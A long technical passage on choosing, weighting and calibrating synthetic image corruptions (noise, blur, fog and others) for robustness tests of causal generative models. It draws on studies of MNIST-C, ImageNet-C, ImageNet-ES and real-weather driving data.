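The MNIST-C paper used measurements to choose a broad set of corruptions, but it gives no cutoff for how similar two corruptions may be. It kept shot and impulse noise but dropped speckle noise, and of the blurs it kept frosted glass and motion blur but dropped defocus and zoom blur. Only six of the sixteen corruptions used on causal generative models are in MNIST-C.

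One of their experiments gives a better idea of how much the candidates duplicate one another. They fine-tuned a network on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each corruption. Average accuracy on the left-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. If most of the candidates had been near-duplicates, training on the other 30 should have helped much more.

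Results for individual perturbations varied widely around the average, though. Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56% to 87%, so the other candidates cover much of what a shift tests. But accuracy on digits with an inverted vertical stripe fell from 91% to 75%.

### The trouble with choosing what hurts

A perturbation that affects no model cannot help to compare models, so some non-triviality requirement is needed. But selecting perturbations for the damage they do makes models look more fragile than they would under a random sample of realistic changes. The selection also depends on which models the researcher used to measure the damage.

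Brightness, for example, lowers the accuracy of MNIST-C's plain convolutional network by only 1.9 points, from 99.2% to 97.3%. A researcher who required a drop of at least two points would have discarded it. Yet one of the networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations classifies only 10% of the brightened digits correctly, which is no better than guessing.

For the same reason, tests of causal generative models should keep JPEG compression, even though it did the least damage on both datasets in the 2025 study by Benhamza and colleagues. It is among the most common changes to real images, and a future model might handle it badly.

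MNIST-C also includes results for ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), a generative classifier like deep CAMA but without a causal graph. Its published average accuracy is 82.46%, compared with 91.21% for the plain convolutional network. These averages include the clean images as a sixteenth condition. Without them, the figures are 81.4% and 90.7%. The network is clearly better overall, but ABS is better on four of the fifteen corruptions: impulse noise, brightness, dotted line and zigzag.

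| Test set | Convolutional network | ABS |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen corruptions | 90.7 | 81.4 |
| All except stripe and fog | 90.5 | 88.0 |
| Impulse noise, brightness, dotted line, zigzag | 95.6 | 97.5 |

Testing on those four alone would reverse the ranking. ABS comes out ahead in only 63 of the 1,365 possible sets of four, but people don't choose corruptions at random. Impulse noise, dotted lines and zigzags all put stray marks on the picture, so someone interested in dirt and scratches could easily pick them without meaning to favour ABS.

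The size of the gap is even less stable than the ranking. The stripe and fog corruptions, on which ABS scores 24% and 52%, account for about three quarters of its nine-point deficit.

Mu and Gilmer tuned the severities to expose the weaknesses of convolutional networks. That should have put the plain network at a disadvantage, so choosing perturbations for the damage they do doesn't explain why ABS did worse than the plain network.

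### Measuring how much two corruptions overlap

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) measures how redundant corruptions are. In the paper, two corruptions overlap if learning to handle one also helps with the other.

To compare corruptions 1 and 2, they train three copies of the same network. Copy $m_1$ trains on a mixture of clean images and images with corruption 1, copy $m_2$ does the same with corruption 2, and a standard copy $s$ sees only clean images. They test all three on clean images and on both corruptions. For each network $m$ and corruption $c$, they then compute

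$$R_c^m = \frac{\text{accuracy of } m \text{ on images with corruption } c}{\text{accuracy of } m \text{ on clean images}}$$

The overlapping score is

$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1} - R_2^{s}}{R_2^{m_2} - R_2^{s}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2} - R_1^{s}}{R_1^{m_1} - R_1^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

The first fraction compares the gain on corruption 2 from training on corruption 1 with the gain from training on corruption 2 itself. The second fraction swaps the two corruptions. The score is 1 if the corruptions are identical and 0 if training on neither one helps with the other.

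Suppose the standard network keeps half its accuracy under either corruption ($R = 0.5$), and the network trained on each corruption reaches $R = 0.9$ on it. If $m_1$ reaches 0.7 on corruption 2 and $m_2$ reaches 0.8 on corruption 1, the fractions are 0.2/0.4 and 0.3/0.4, and their average, the overlapping score, is 0.625.

Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C's fifteen main corruptions, using two network designs that gave very similar results. The noises overlap strongly with one another. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlap because they all damage fine texture. Brightness overlaps much less with the other corruptions. An average over ImageNet-C therefore gives more weight to texture damage than to changes in lighting.

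This bias shows up in published methods for making classifiers more robust. Laugros and colleagues compared four such methods with a standard network. The methods lowered the error score by 10 to 22 points on the eight corruptions that overlap most (three noises, four blurs and pixelation), but by only 5 to 10 points on the other seven.

Laugros and colleagues also found two changes that don't overlap with any ImageNet-C corruption. One paints a uniform border around the image, and the other covers part of it with a uniform square. Three of the four "robust" networks did worse than the standard network on both.

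### What this means for the sixteen corruptions

The set used on causal generative models has sixteen perturbations, including four kinds of noise and four of blur, which together make up half the score under an unweighted average. If pixelation and JPEG compression are included, ten of the sixteen damage texture. Adding speckle noise to the original fifteen made the imbalance slightly worse.

Suppose model A has an FID of 10 under each of the four noises and 40 under each of the other twelve corruptions, while model B has an FID of 34 under all sixteen. The unweighted averages are 32.5 for A and 34 for B, so A looks more robust. If the four noises count as one corruption, A's average rises to 37.7 while B's stays at 34, and B looks more robust.

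Counting how many perturbations each model wins on has the same weakness. In part of their 2026 comparison, Benhamza and colleagues report which models are more robust for "most perturbations". A model that wins on every noise and blur corruption needs only one more win for a majority of the sixteen. Similarly, their 2025 finding that some interventions are more robust under all four types of noise is closer to one result than to four independent confirmations.

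However, these scores come from photograph classifiers, and overlap can depend on the model and the data. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network that thresholds pixels handled shot noise well but impulse noise badly, although both are types of noise. Researchers should therefore remeasure overlap for causal generative models.

The formula works with FID in place of $R$. Lower FID is better, which reverses the sign of both the numerator and the denominator of each fraction, so the result has the same meaning. The main obstacle is the amount of training, because sixteen corruptions, three models and two datasets would require 96 additional runs. The fractions also become unreliable for corruptions that do little damage to begin with, such as JPEG compression, because the denominator is close to zero.

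Another method takes less work because it uses scores the robustness test already produces. Each corruption has twelve FIDs per dataset at a given severity, one for each combination of three models and four interventions. If two corruptions are near-duplicates, the counterfactual models that do badly under one should also do badly under the other, so the two lists of FIDs should correlate. Some counterfactual models may do worse under nearly every corruption, which would make all the corruptions look related, so the researcher should first subtract each model's average. Twelve scores from three trained networks are only enough for a rough grouping.

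### Groups, balance and size

In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) used the overlapping score to build test sets. They computed it for every pair among 40 candidate corruptions, then used a clustering algorithm to group corruptions with similar patterns of overlap. They describe five of the six resulting groups as spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, while the sixth is a mixture.

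To check the groups, they tested 21 classifiers on all 40 corruptions. The classifiers' results on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups.

They then drew thousands of test sets at random and measured how well each predicted the classifiers' robustness on five datasets of real images, such as sketches and photographs from unusual viewpoints. The table shows the average correlations for sets with equal numbers from each group.

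| Groups included | Corruptions per group | Total | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Six corruptions from six groups predict almost as well as twelve from four. When Laugros and colleagues spread the sets of twelve less and less evenly across groups, the correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680. None of these differences is large, but they all favor broad, balanced sets.

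The earlier paper suggests adding a corruption only if it overlaps with nothing already in the set. The later results support allowing some overlap, because adding a second and third member of each group still improved the prediction slightly. Near-duplicates do little harm if every group has the same number of them.

By this standard, the sixteen corruptions lack one that mainly changes colour, even though badly set white balance is a common fault in photographs of faces. Only elastic transformation mainly moves parts of the image around.

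### When training images resemble the test

A model can also do well because its training included something similar to the test. Many researchers augment their training data with altered copies of the images. They usually leave out the exact corruptions they will test, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that this precaution isn't enough. In one experiment, they trained networks on images made by overlaying slightly shifted copies of the same picture. These networks had never seen motion blur but handled it much better than a network trained on clean images, because the overlaid copies look like a blur.

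To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues take a network trained without the augmentations in question and record how each transformation changes the features in its last hidden layer, averaged over a sample of images. This gives every transformation $t$ a list of numbers $f(t)$. The distance from a set of augmentations $A$ to a corruption $c$ is

$$d(A, c) = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \bar{f}(c) \big\rVert$$

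where $\bar{f}(c)$ is the average over random versions of the corruption. They use the closest augmentation instead of the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. When they mixed impulse noise with motion blur in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with 512 different combinations of augmentations, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions to CIFAR-10. For twelve of the fifteen, error tended to be lower when the distance was smaller (rank correlation above 0.6). The exceptions were brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.

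If a method succeeds because its training augmentations resemble the test corruptions, its advantage should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and selected the 10 least similar to ImageNet-C, while keeping the average difficulty the same for a network trained with only basic augmentation. Matching the difficulty avoids the bias of choosing corruptions for how much they harm performance. The table shows error rates in percent.

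| Training | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic augmentation only | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment (a varied mixture of edits) | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |

All seven augmentation methods tested on ImageNet did worse on the new set. Patch Gaussian's advantage over basic training fell from almost nine points to about one, and it dropped behind AutoAugment. Five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop.

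The distance measure can miss near-duplicates. It placed one of the new noises far from ImageNet-C, even though that noise is much like impulse noise with dark pixels instead of bright ones.

The causal generative models in the 2025 study trained on clean images, so deliberate augmentation is not a concern until researchers compare them with models trained differently. Diffusion models, which the 2026 paper adds, learn by removing Gaussian noise from images. The part of the model that removes noise has therefore trained on Gaussian noise, though perhaps the encoder has not, and a model that scores well under Gaussian noise might not score well under frost.

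A researcher can check for this by computing Mintun and colleagues' distance, using features from a network trained to estimate Pendulum's four variables. Or the researcher can retrain the model without the suspect augmentation and see whether its advantage disappears. Retraining takes more compute but doesn't depend on a measure of similarity.

### A selection procedure for a causal generative model

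1. List candidates by the cause they change, and include colour and spatial changes as well as the sixteen corruptions.
2. Remove any that make the labels false. Covering part of the image adds breadth, for example, but on Pendulum the square must not hide the pendulum, the light or the shadow. The program that draws the images can place it elsewhere.
3. Group the remaining candidates by how their FIDs correlate across counterfactual models. Keep a harmless candidate if it is common in the real world.
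4. Take the same number from each group. To stay comparable with earlier studies, keep all sixteen but average within each group before averaging across groups.
5. List everything done to the training images, including noise that is part of the training method, and report the perturbations that resemble it separately.
6. Set aside a few dissimilar perturbations until the models are final. ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions are a poor choice for this because, as Mintun and colleagues point out, they resemble the main ones.
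7. Fix the list before comparing models, publish the score for every perturbation, and recompute the ranking with each group left out in turn. If the order changes when one group is missing, name that group alongside the result.

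## Checking whether a perturbation resembles a real shift

With synthetic perturbations, researchers don't have to photograph real fog or camera shake. Whether the perturbations can replace such photographs depends on how realistic they are, and researchers use "realistic" in three senses.

Saying that a perturbation resembles a real shift can mean that the perturbed image looks like a real one. It can also mean that the change occurs where the model will be used, about as often as the test assumes. Mu and Gilmer's realism principle for MNIST-C is a loose version of this second meaning, and so is the question of which real-world cause a perturbation alters. Finally, resemblance can mean that a model's performance under the perturbation predicts its performance under the real shift.

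A perturbation can be realistic in how it looks, in whether the model will encounter it, or in how it affects performance. Synthetic JPEG compression looks exactly like real compression because the same software produces both, but it is irrelevant if the camera passes uncompressed images to the model. Synthetic snow looks little like real snow, but in one study of driving scenes, performance on synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well.

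### Weighting by frequency

Hendrycks and Dietterich include frequency in their definition of corruption robustness. For a classifier $f$ and a set of corruptions $c$, it amounts to

$$R(f) = \sum_c P_C(c)\; P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)$$

The first factor, $P_C(c)$, approximates how often corruption $c$ occurs in the real world, and the second is the classifier's accuracy on images with that corruption. The published ImageNet-C score doesn't estimate these frequencies. It weights all fifteen corruption types equally and counts all five severities of each, as if heavy frost were as common as light compression.

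Equal weights can change which model ranks first. Suppose two causal generative models have the following invented FIDs (lower is better) and will be used either on indoor phone photographs or on images from an outdoor camera in a cold region.

| Perturbation | FID, model A | FID, model B | Frequency, indoor phone | Frequency, outdoor camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 20 | 35 | 30% | 10% |
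| Motion blur | 30 | 40 | 25% | 10% |
| JPEG compression | 10 | 25 | 44% | 20% |
| Frost | 80 | 30 | 1% | 60% |

| Weighting | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35.0 | 32.5 | B |
| Indoor phone | 18.7 | 31.8 | A |
| Outdoor camera | 55.0 | 30.5 | B |

Someone who used the equally weighted average to choose a model for indoor phone photographs would pick the wrong one. Rough frequencies are enough to prevent this. If the other three perturbations keep their proportions, model A stays ahead until frost affects about 22% of the phone images, so the person only needs to know that frost is much rarer than that.

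These weighted scores are averages of separate FIDs, not the FID of one mixed set of images. The weights can also reflect harm as well as frequency, since a rare fault that causes serious harm may deserve more weight than a common one that causes little.

### Do corruption scores predict natural shifts?

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They call a shift synthetic if it was made by modifying existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. One of their natural shifts is ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure.

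They argue that a fair comparison has to allow for accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose one classifier drops from 80% on the usual test to 75% on the shifted one, and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to the results of 78 standard models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a given ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

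$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Many models had high effective robustness to image corruptions, but among nonstandard models this correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to shifts between datasets better than robustness to most others did, but training on those corruptions did not make models substantially more robust to the shifts.

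Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that robustness to synthetic shifts doesn't carry over to natural ones. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet object names together with the word "blurry". They then compared classifiers' errors on these photographs with their errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs. The table shows error rates in percent for six versions of the same network. AugMix trains on random mixtures of simple edits, and DeepAugment on images distorted by a deliberately damaged neural network.

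| Training | Ordinary images | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| With speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |

Across all ten networks, the rank correlation between synthetic and real blur error is about 0.94. Ordinary accuracy, the basis of Taori and colleagues' objection, doesn't fully account for this correlation. The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix is slightly worse than the standard one on ordinary images but 7 points better on real blur.

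The ranking carries over from synthetic to real blur better than the size of the improvement does. The same network gains 20 points on synthetic blur, almost three times its gain on real blur. Someone who knew only the synthetic result would choose the right network but expect too large an improvement on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, each real-blur error rate has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so these results can't establish whether AugMix or DeepAugment does better on real blur.

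The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different natural shifts. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in whatever changed between two rounds of collecting photographs, and there is no particular reason to expect a model that tolerates blur to handle those changes better. The Flickr photographs, however, contain the fault that the corruption imitates. Taori and colleagues themselves found that a model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a third dataset, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

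Hendrycks and colleagues also found a natural shift on which such training barely helped. They trained networks to classify shopfronts in North America and tested them on shopfronts in France. The error of a standard network rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and training on the best of four kinds of altered images lowered this only to 55.4%. Testing on images from an older camera raised the standard network's error only to 28.6%. Corruption tests are therefore a poor substitute for testing on images from another country.

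These results date from 2020, and the correlations depend on the models of the time. The results are better evidence about whether corruptions can serve as proxies for particular kinds of real shift than about how a current model will score.

### Choosing corruptions to track natural shifts

The balanced corruption sets that Laugros and colleagues built had an average correlation of 0.748 with five natural test sets. They ran the same comparison for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, its companion dataset of subtler changes. One reached 0.702 and the other 0.650.

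The results behind the average varied by test set. The balanced sets predicted performance on sketches and artistic renditions much better than either existing benchmark did. They did worse on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.785, compared with more than 0.85 for both existing benchmarks.

That last figure seems to contradict the correlation of 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found between corruptions and ImageNetV2. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies measured robustness. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting the drop expected from a model's ordinary accuracy. If weaker networks lose more accuracy under every kind of shift, the plain drops will correlate even when the corruptions provide no specific information about the natural shift. The two studies also used different models.

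Some of the correlation that Laugros and colleagues report may reflect the general quality of their models. They say they checked that the models had comparable accuracy on ordinary images, but the 21 models include a small standard network and an adversarially trained one. In the 2020 blur study, a network with the same adversarial training limit (ε = 4/255) misclassified 46.2% of ordinary images, about twice the error of its standard counterpart.

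The same problem could arise with causal generative models. If a model reconstructs clean images badly, its outputs may change little under both synthetic and real noise simply because they contain little detail. Three models are too few to fit a curve like β, so a researcher should at least report clean reconstruction error next to the robustness score.

### Real driving scenes in bad weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how synthetic corruptions and real weather affect segmentation models, which assign every pixel of an image to a category such as road or pedestrian. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather, mostly in Germany. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images altered with the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at severity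 3, and then on ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog.

The score was the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The table shows how strongly the models' scores under a synthetic condition correlated with their scores under a real one.

| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
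| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

How realistic a corruption looked was a poor guide to how well it predicted performance under real conditions. Agnihotri and colleagues note that synthetic snow looks different from real snow to a human, yet it had the highest correlation of the individual corruptions they report. Frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. They suggest that frost and real fog affect the models in moderately similar ways. Synthetic fog is patchy and has dark areas, so it may match an even haze less well than the pale ice of the frost corruption does.

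The low correlation for brightness is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness function lightens images, whereas night darkens them and adds headlights and street lamps. The result shows that brightening is a bad substitute for night, but not whether a darkening function would be a good one.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average over synthetic corruptions is a reliable proxy for real conditions. This probably overstates its reliability, because they did not adjust for how well each model segments clean images. A better model tends to score higher under all conditions, which raises every correlation in the table. The correlation for fog, 0.349, is more informative because it is low despite this effect, but it is imprecise. The study lists 26 combinations of network parts trained on Cityscapes, and with 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.349 would be compatible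 with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.65.

### Photographs under controlled light

Photographs from Flickr or the street contain real faults, but nobody knows exactly what caused each fault or how severe it is. Friedman and Chowers describe this as a trade-off between control and realism. ImageNet-ES provides some control and some realism by photographing existing images again under chosen conditions. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek et al., 2024) introduced the dataset, with 202,000 photographs made from 2,000 small ImageNet pictures.

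They displayed each picture on a monitor and photographed it with a real camera. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), which uses the dataset for testing, the room light was either on or off. In each lighting condition, the camera took five photographs with automatic exposure and 27 with fixed settings, one for each combination of three sensitivities (ISO 250, 2000 and 16000), three shutter times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16).

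A monitor produces its own light, so room light has a limited effect on how the displayed object looks. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek et al., 2025) therefore introduces a second version, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which uses printed pictures and six lighting conditions to cover a wider range of lighting.

Even a real photograph can be unrealistic if photographs like it are rare. The longest shutter time lets in 250 times as much light as the shortest, the highest ISO amplifies the signal 64 times as much as the lowest, and the widest aperture admits about 10 times as much light as the narrowest, so the brightest combination of settings records the same scene about 160,000 times brighter than the darkest. Some of the 27 photographs must be almost black or almost white, and few people would keep them. The automatic exposures are closer to what a deployed model would receive, but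 the fixed settings are better for finding out which camera setting causes a failure.

Baek and colleagues report that existing digital augmentations do not cover the shifts in ImageNet-ES. Training on its real photographs together with those augmentations made models more robust, even on conventional benchmarks.

Because each photograph shows a known picture, a researcher can also apply a synthetic corruption to that same picture and compare a model's responses to the photograph and the corrupted picture. This comparison is more direct than the one in the driving study, where the synthetic and real images showed different streets.

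### Using distance to make corruptions more physical

Another approach is to improve the corruption function itself. Kar and colleagues' 3D Common Corruptions account for the scene's geometry. The ImageNet version, as Wang and colleagues list it, has fog that depends on distance and separate blurs for a camera focused too near, focused too far, moving sideways or moving forwards. It also includes low-light noise, camera flash and video compression.

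Fog shows why distance matters. In the usual physical model, a pixel with clean value $x$ at distance $d$ becomes

$$x' = t\,x + (1 - t)\,A, \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

where $A$ is the colour of the fog and β its density. With β = 0.02 per metre, which is thick fog with a visibility of about 200 metres, a face 2 metres away keeps 96% of its contrast and a building 50 metres away keeps 37%.

At severity 1, ImageNet-C's fog reduces contrast to 40% of its original level across the whole image. Real fog would reduce the contrast of a face 2 metres away that much only if visibility were under 10 metres. So for portraits like those in CelebA, even the mildest synthetic fog represents a condition that hardly ever occurs.

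Functions of this kind need a measured or estimated distance for every pixel, and errors in the estimates can put fog or blur in the wrong place. Pendulum's flat drawings have no such distances. Better physics also doesn't guarantee better prediction, since synthetic snow predicts well despite its crude physics. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to extend their comparison to 3D Common Corruptions, which would test whether better physics improves prediction.

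### From classifiers to causal generative models

All the comparisons above tested classifiers or segmentation models, so their results may not apply to a causal generative model. A classifier can ignore a change that doesn't affect the category, but a generator may reproduce that change in its output. For example, real fog and synthetic frost might lower segmentation scores by similar amounts and still cause a generator to produce quite different faces.

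A direct test needs real images whose causes are known. The Causal Chambers, computer-controlled laboratory devices built to test causal methods, are a promising source. In one, a computer sets the colour of a light source and rotates two polarizing filters, and a camera photographs the light that passes through.

A researcher could train a causal generative model on photographs taken at one exposure, then repeat the same light and filter settings at a shorter exposure. The causal variables would be identical in both sets, so any difference between the counterfactual outputs would come from the camera. The researcher could then apply synthetic darkening and noise to the first set and check whether they cause the same errors as the real shorter exposure. The researcher could also obtain the correct counterfactual by setting the light to the chosen value and taking another photograph. Results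 from such a simple scene may not apply to faces.

### A decision procedure

A researcher who has a particular use in mind can check the perturbations with a fairly small number of real images:

1. Name the setting. Write down which camera takes the images, what software processes them and which images actually reach the model.
2. Look through a random sample from that setting and count the faults. If a fault appears in none of 300 images, its true frequency is probably below 1%.
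3. Make a small set of real pairs, in which the same scene appears with and without the fault.
4. Apply the synthetic version to the images without the fault, and compare the model's response to the real and synthetic versions.
5. Keep the perturbation if the responses match. Change its weight if they match but the fault is rarer or more common than the test assumes. Drop it from the average if the fault doesn't occur or the responses differ, and use the real images instead where possible.

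The researcher should make these decisions using models other than those being compared, or at least before seeing the compared models' final scores. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to drop a perturbation because a favoured model fails on it.

### Example: a face model for phone cameras

Suppose a model trained on CelebA(SMILE) will edit portraits that people take with their phones. To decide which of the sixteen corruptions belong in the test, its owner needs to know how often each fault occurs in the photographs people submit, rather than in all the photographs they take, because people delete many blurred pictures before submitting any.

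For the real pairs, the researcher could borrow the method of ImageNet-ES Diverse. They would print 200 CelebA photographs and use a phone to photograph each print in bright, even light, and then again in dim light, with the phone moving, and out of focus. The bright picture is the clean version, so any effect of printing appears in both pictures of a pair. Prints also keep the labels fixed, whereas a live person might squint under a lamp, which would change the "eyes open" label.

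To judge whether a perturbation matches a real shift, the researcher should compare both how much the output changes and which causal variables the encoder gets wrong. In this invented example, the numbers are average shifts in the encoder's estimates relative to the bright picture.

| Input | Smile | Mouth open | Eyes open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real picture in dim light | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.20 |
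| Gaussian noise | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Darkening followed by noise | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.17 |

Gaussian noise causes errors of about the right size, but mostly in the wrong variable, smile. The intervention do(smile = 0.8) sets smile to a constant, which removes that error. A test with Gaussian noise would make this intervention look safe, although real dim light would still disturb the eyes. Darkening followed by noise is a much better substitute for dim light here.

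If the owner already has many phone photographs, their metadata can supply further evidence. Phones usually record the ISO and shutter time of each picture. A simple comparison of high-ISO and low-ISO pictures would be misleading, because a phone raises the ISO when the scene is dark, so the two groups differ in light as well as noise. Drenkow and colleagues separate such influences with the average causal effect of a camera factor $V$ on a performance score $M$:

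$$\mathrm{ACE} = E[M \mid do(V = \tilde v)] - E[M \mid do(V = v)]$$

To estimate it, they fit a model that predicts the score from $V$ and the factors to adjust for, such as the light. They predict each image's score twice, once for each value of $V$, and average the difference. This requires a causal graph of the camera and a record of the relevant factors. For the face model, $M$ could be whether the encoder's estimate of "smile" agrees with a human label.

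The following table sorts the sixteen corruptions for this use. The last column contains starting assumptions for the researcher to check, not measured results.

| Corruptions | Likely cause on a phone | Real version to compare | Starting decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, pixelation | Messaging apps, enlarging a distant face | Send the bright pictures through an app, or take them from further away | Keep, with a high weight |
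| Motion blur, defocus blur | Shaking hand, missed focus | Move the phone, or focus on something nearer | Keep |
| Gaussian noise, shot noise | Dim rooms | Take the picture in dim light | Combine with darkening; replace with real pictures if the phone's noise reduction changes the pattern |
| Brightness, contrast | Overexposure, flat light | Change the exposure by hand | Keep, and add a version that darkens |
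| Frosted glass blur, fog | Greasy or steamed-up lens | Touch or breathe on the lens | Keep only if the responses match |
| Snow, frost | Winter portraits, icy windows | Take a few pictures outdoors in winter | Give a low weight and report separately |
| Impulse noise, speckle noise, zoom blur, elastic transformation | None that is common | None | Drop, unless one of them predicts the response to a real fault |

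The exception in the last row covers cases like frost and real fog. If speckle noise caused the same errors as dim light across several models and interventions, it would be useful in the test even though phones don't produce speckle.

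## Setting severity and producing the perturbed dataset

After choosing the perturbations, a researcher still has to set the strength of each one. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave every ImageNet-C corruption five severity levels because real damage varies in intensity. They describe the range as "from negligible to pulverizing" but give no rule for choosing the constants that set each level.

### Level 3 is not a fixed strength

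Severity levels are not comparable across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog hides an object's class more often than brightness does. They correct for this only in the score, by dividing a classifier's errors under each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so the images themselves still differ in severity.

Even closely related corruptions can start to lower accuracy at different severity levels. In *SwordBench* (2026), the accuracy of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, drops visibly from level 3 with Gaussian noise but only from level 4 with shot noise.

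The effect of a severity level also depends on the image. At severity 3 on a flat mid-grey image, Gaussian noise typically changes a colour value by 0.18 and brightness changes it by 0.3, while contrast and defocus blur change nothing. On a flat white image, brightness has no effect either.

The levels of a single corruption can also be uneven. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measures each level with several distances, including peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as pixel differences grow. For a fault that raises the black level, PSNR is 17.5 at level 1, 17.6 at level 2 and 15.6 at level 5, so level 2 is slightly milder than level 1 by this measure.

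Two models can still be compared fairly on the same corrupted images, but comparisons between corruptions depend on the chosen constants. For example, the 2025 finding that contrast does the most damage on Pendulum might not hold with other constants.

### Matching strengths by distance

To make corruptions comparable, a researcher can choose a distance $D$ between images and a target τ, then adjust each corruption's setting θ until the average over $n$ clean images reaches the target:

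$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(x_i,\, c_\theta(x_i)\big) = \tau$$

The simplest $D$ is the root-mean-square difference between pixels. It suits noise but ignores what the pixels depict. If a Pendulum shadow covers 40 of the image's 9,216 pixels and is 0.7 darker than the white background, erasing it gives a distance of 0.046. Gaussian noise at severity 1 gives a larger distance, about 0.057, but leaves the shadow easy to see.

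Perceptual distances estimate how different two images look. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features a neural network extracts from each image. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) compared LPIPS and pixel distance with a standard classifier's error rates on CIFAR-10-C. Across severity levels, LPIPS tracked the error rates better than pixel distance did for every type of corruption except noise.

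Perceptual distances differ, however, in how sensitive they are to particular corruptions. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) converts each ImageNet-C corruption into the amount of Gaussian noise that is equally strong under a given metric. LPIPS was less sensitive to fog than the other two metrics, and the researchers judged it too insensitive to such changes, including changes in contrast. A multi-scale version of SSIM was unusually sensitive to zoom. Matching corruptions by LPIPS would therefore probably set the severity too high for fog and contrast, the corruptions that fade the shadow on Pendulum.

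*RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for models that estimate motion and depth, sets noise to an SSIM of 0.2 and blur, colour, quality and weather corruptions to 0.7, because these values looked about equally strong. To check this, 14 people each saw a clean image next to versions at SSIM 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and picked the one that was clearly damaged but still plausible. They agreed with the benchmark's choice 87% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. This supports the rough setting, but the options were too far apart to show that 0.7 is better than, say, 0.6.

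Equal steps in a setting do not generally produce equal changes in appearance. *Learning Ordinal Degradation Representations with Textual Priors for Diffusion-Based Blind Image Super-Resolution* (2025) accounts for this by measuring the average LPIPS at a grid of settings, always on the same clean images, and interpolating between neighbouring points. A researcher can also use these measurements to choose five evenly spaced LPIPS distances and find the settings that produce them.

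### Matching strengths by what people can read

A distance doesn't show when an image has become unreadable. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object. On Pendulum, the equivalent limit is where the shadow disappears.

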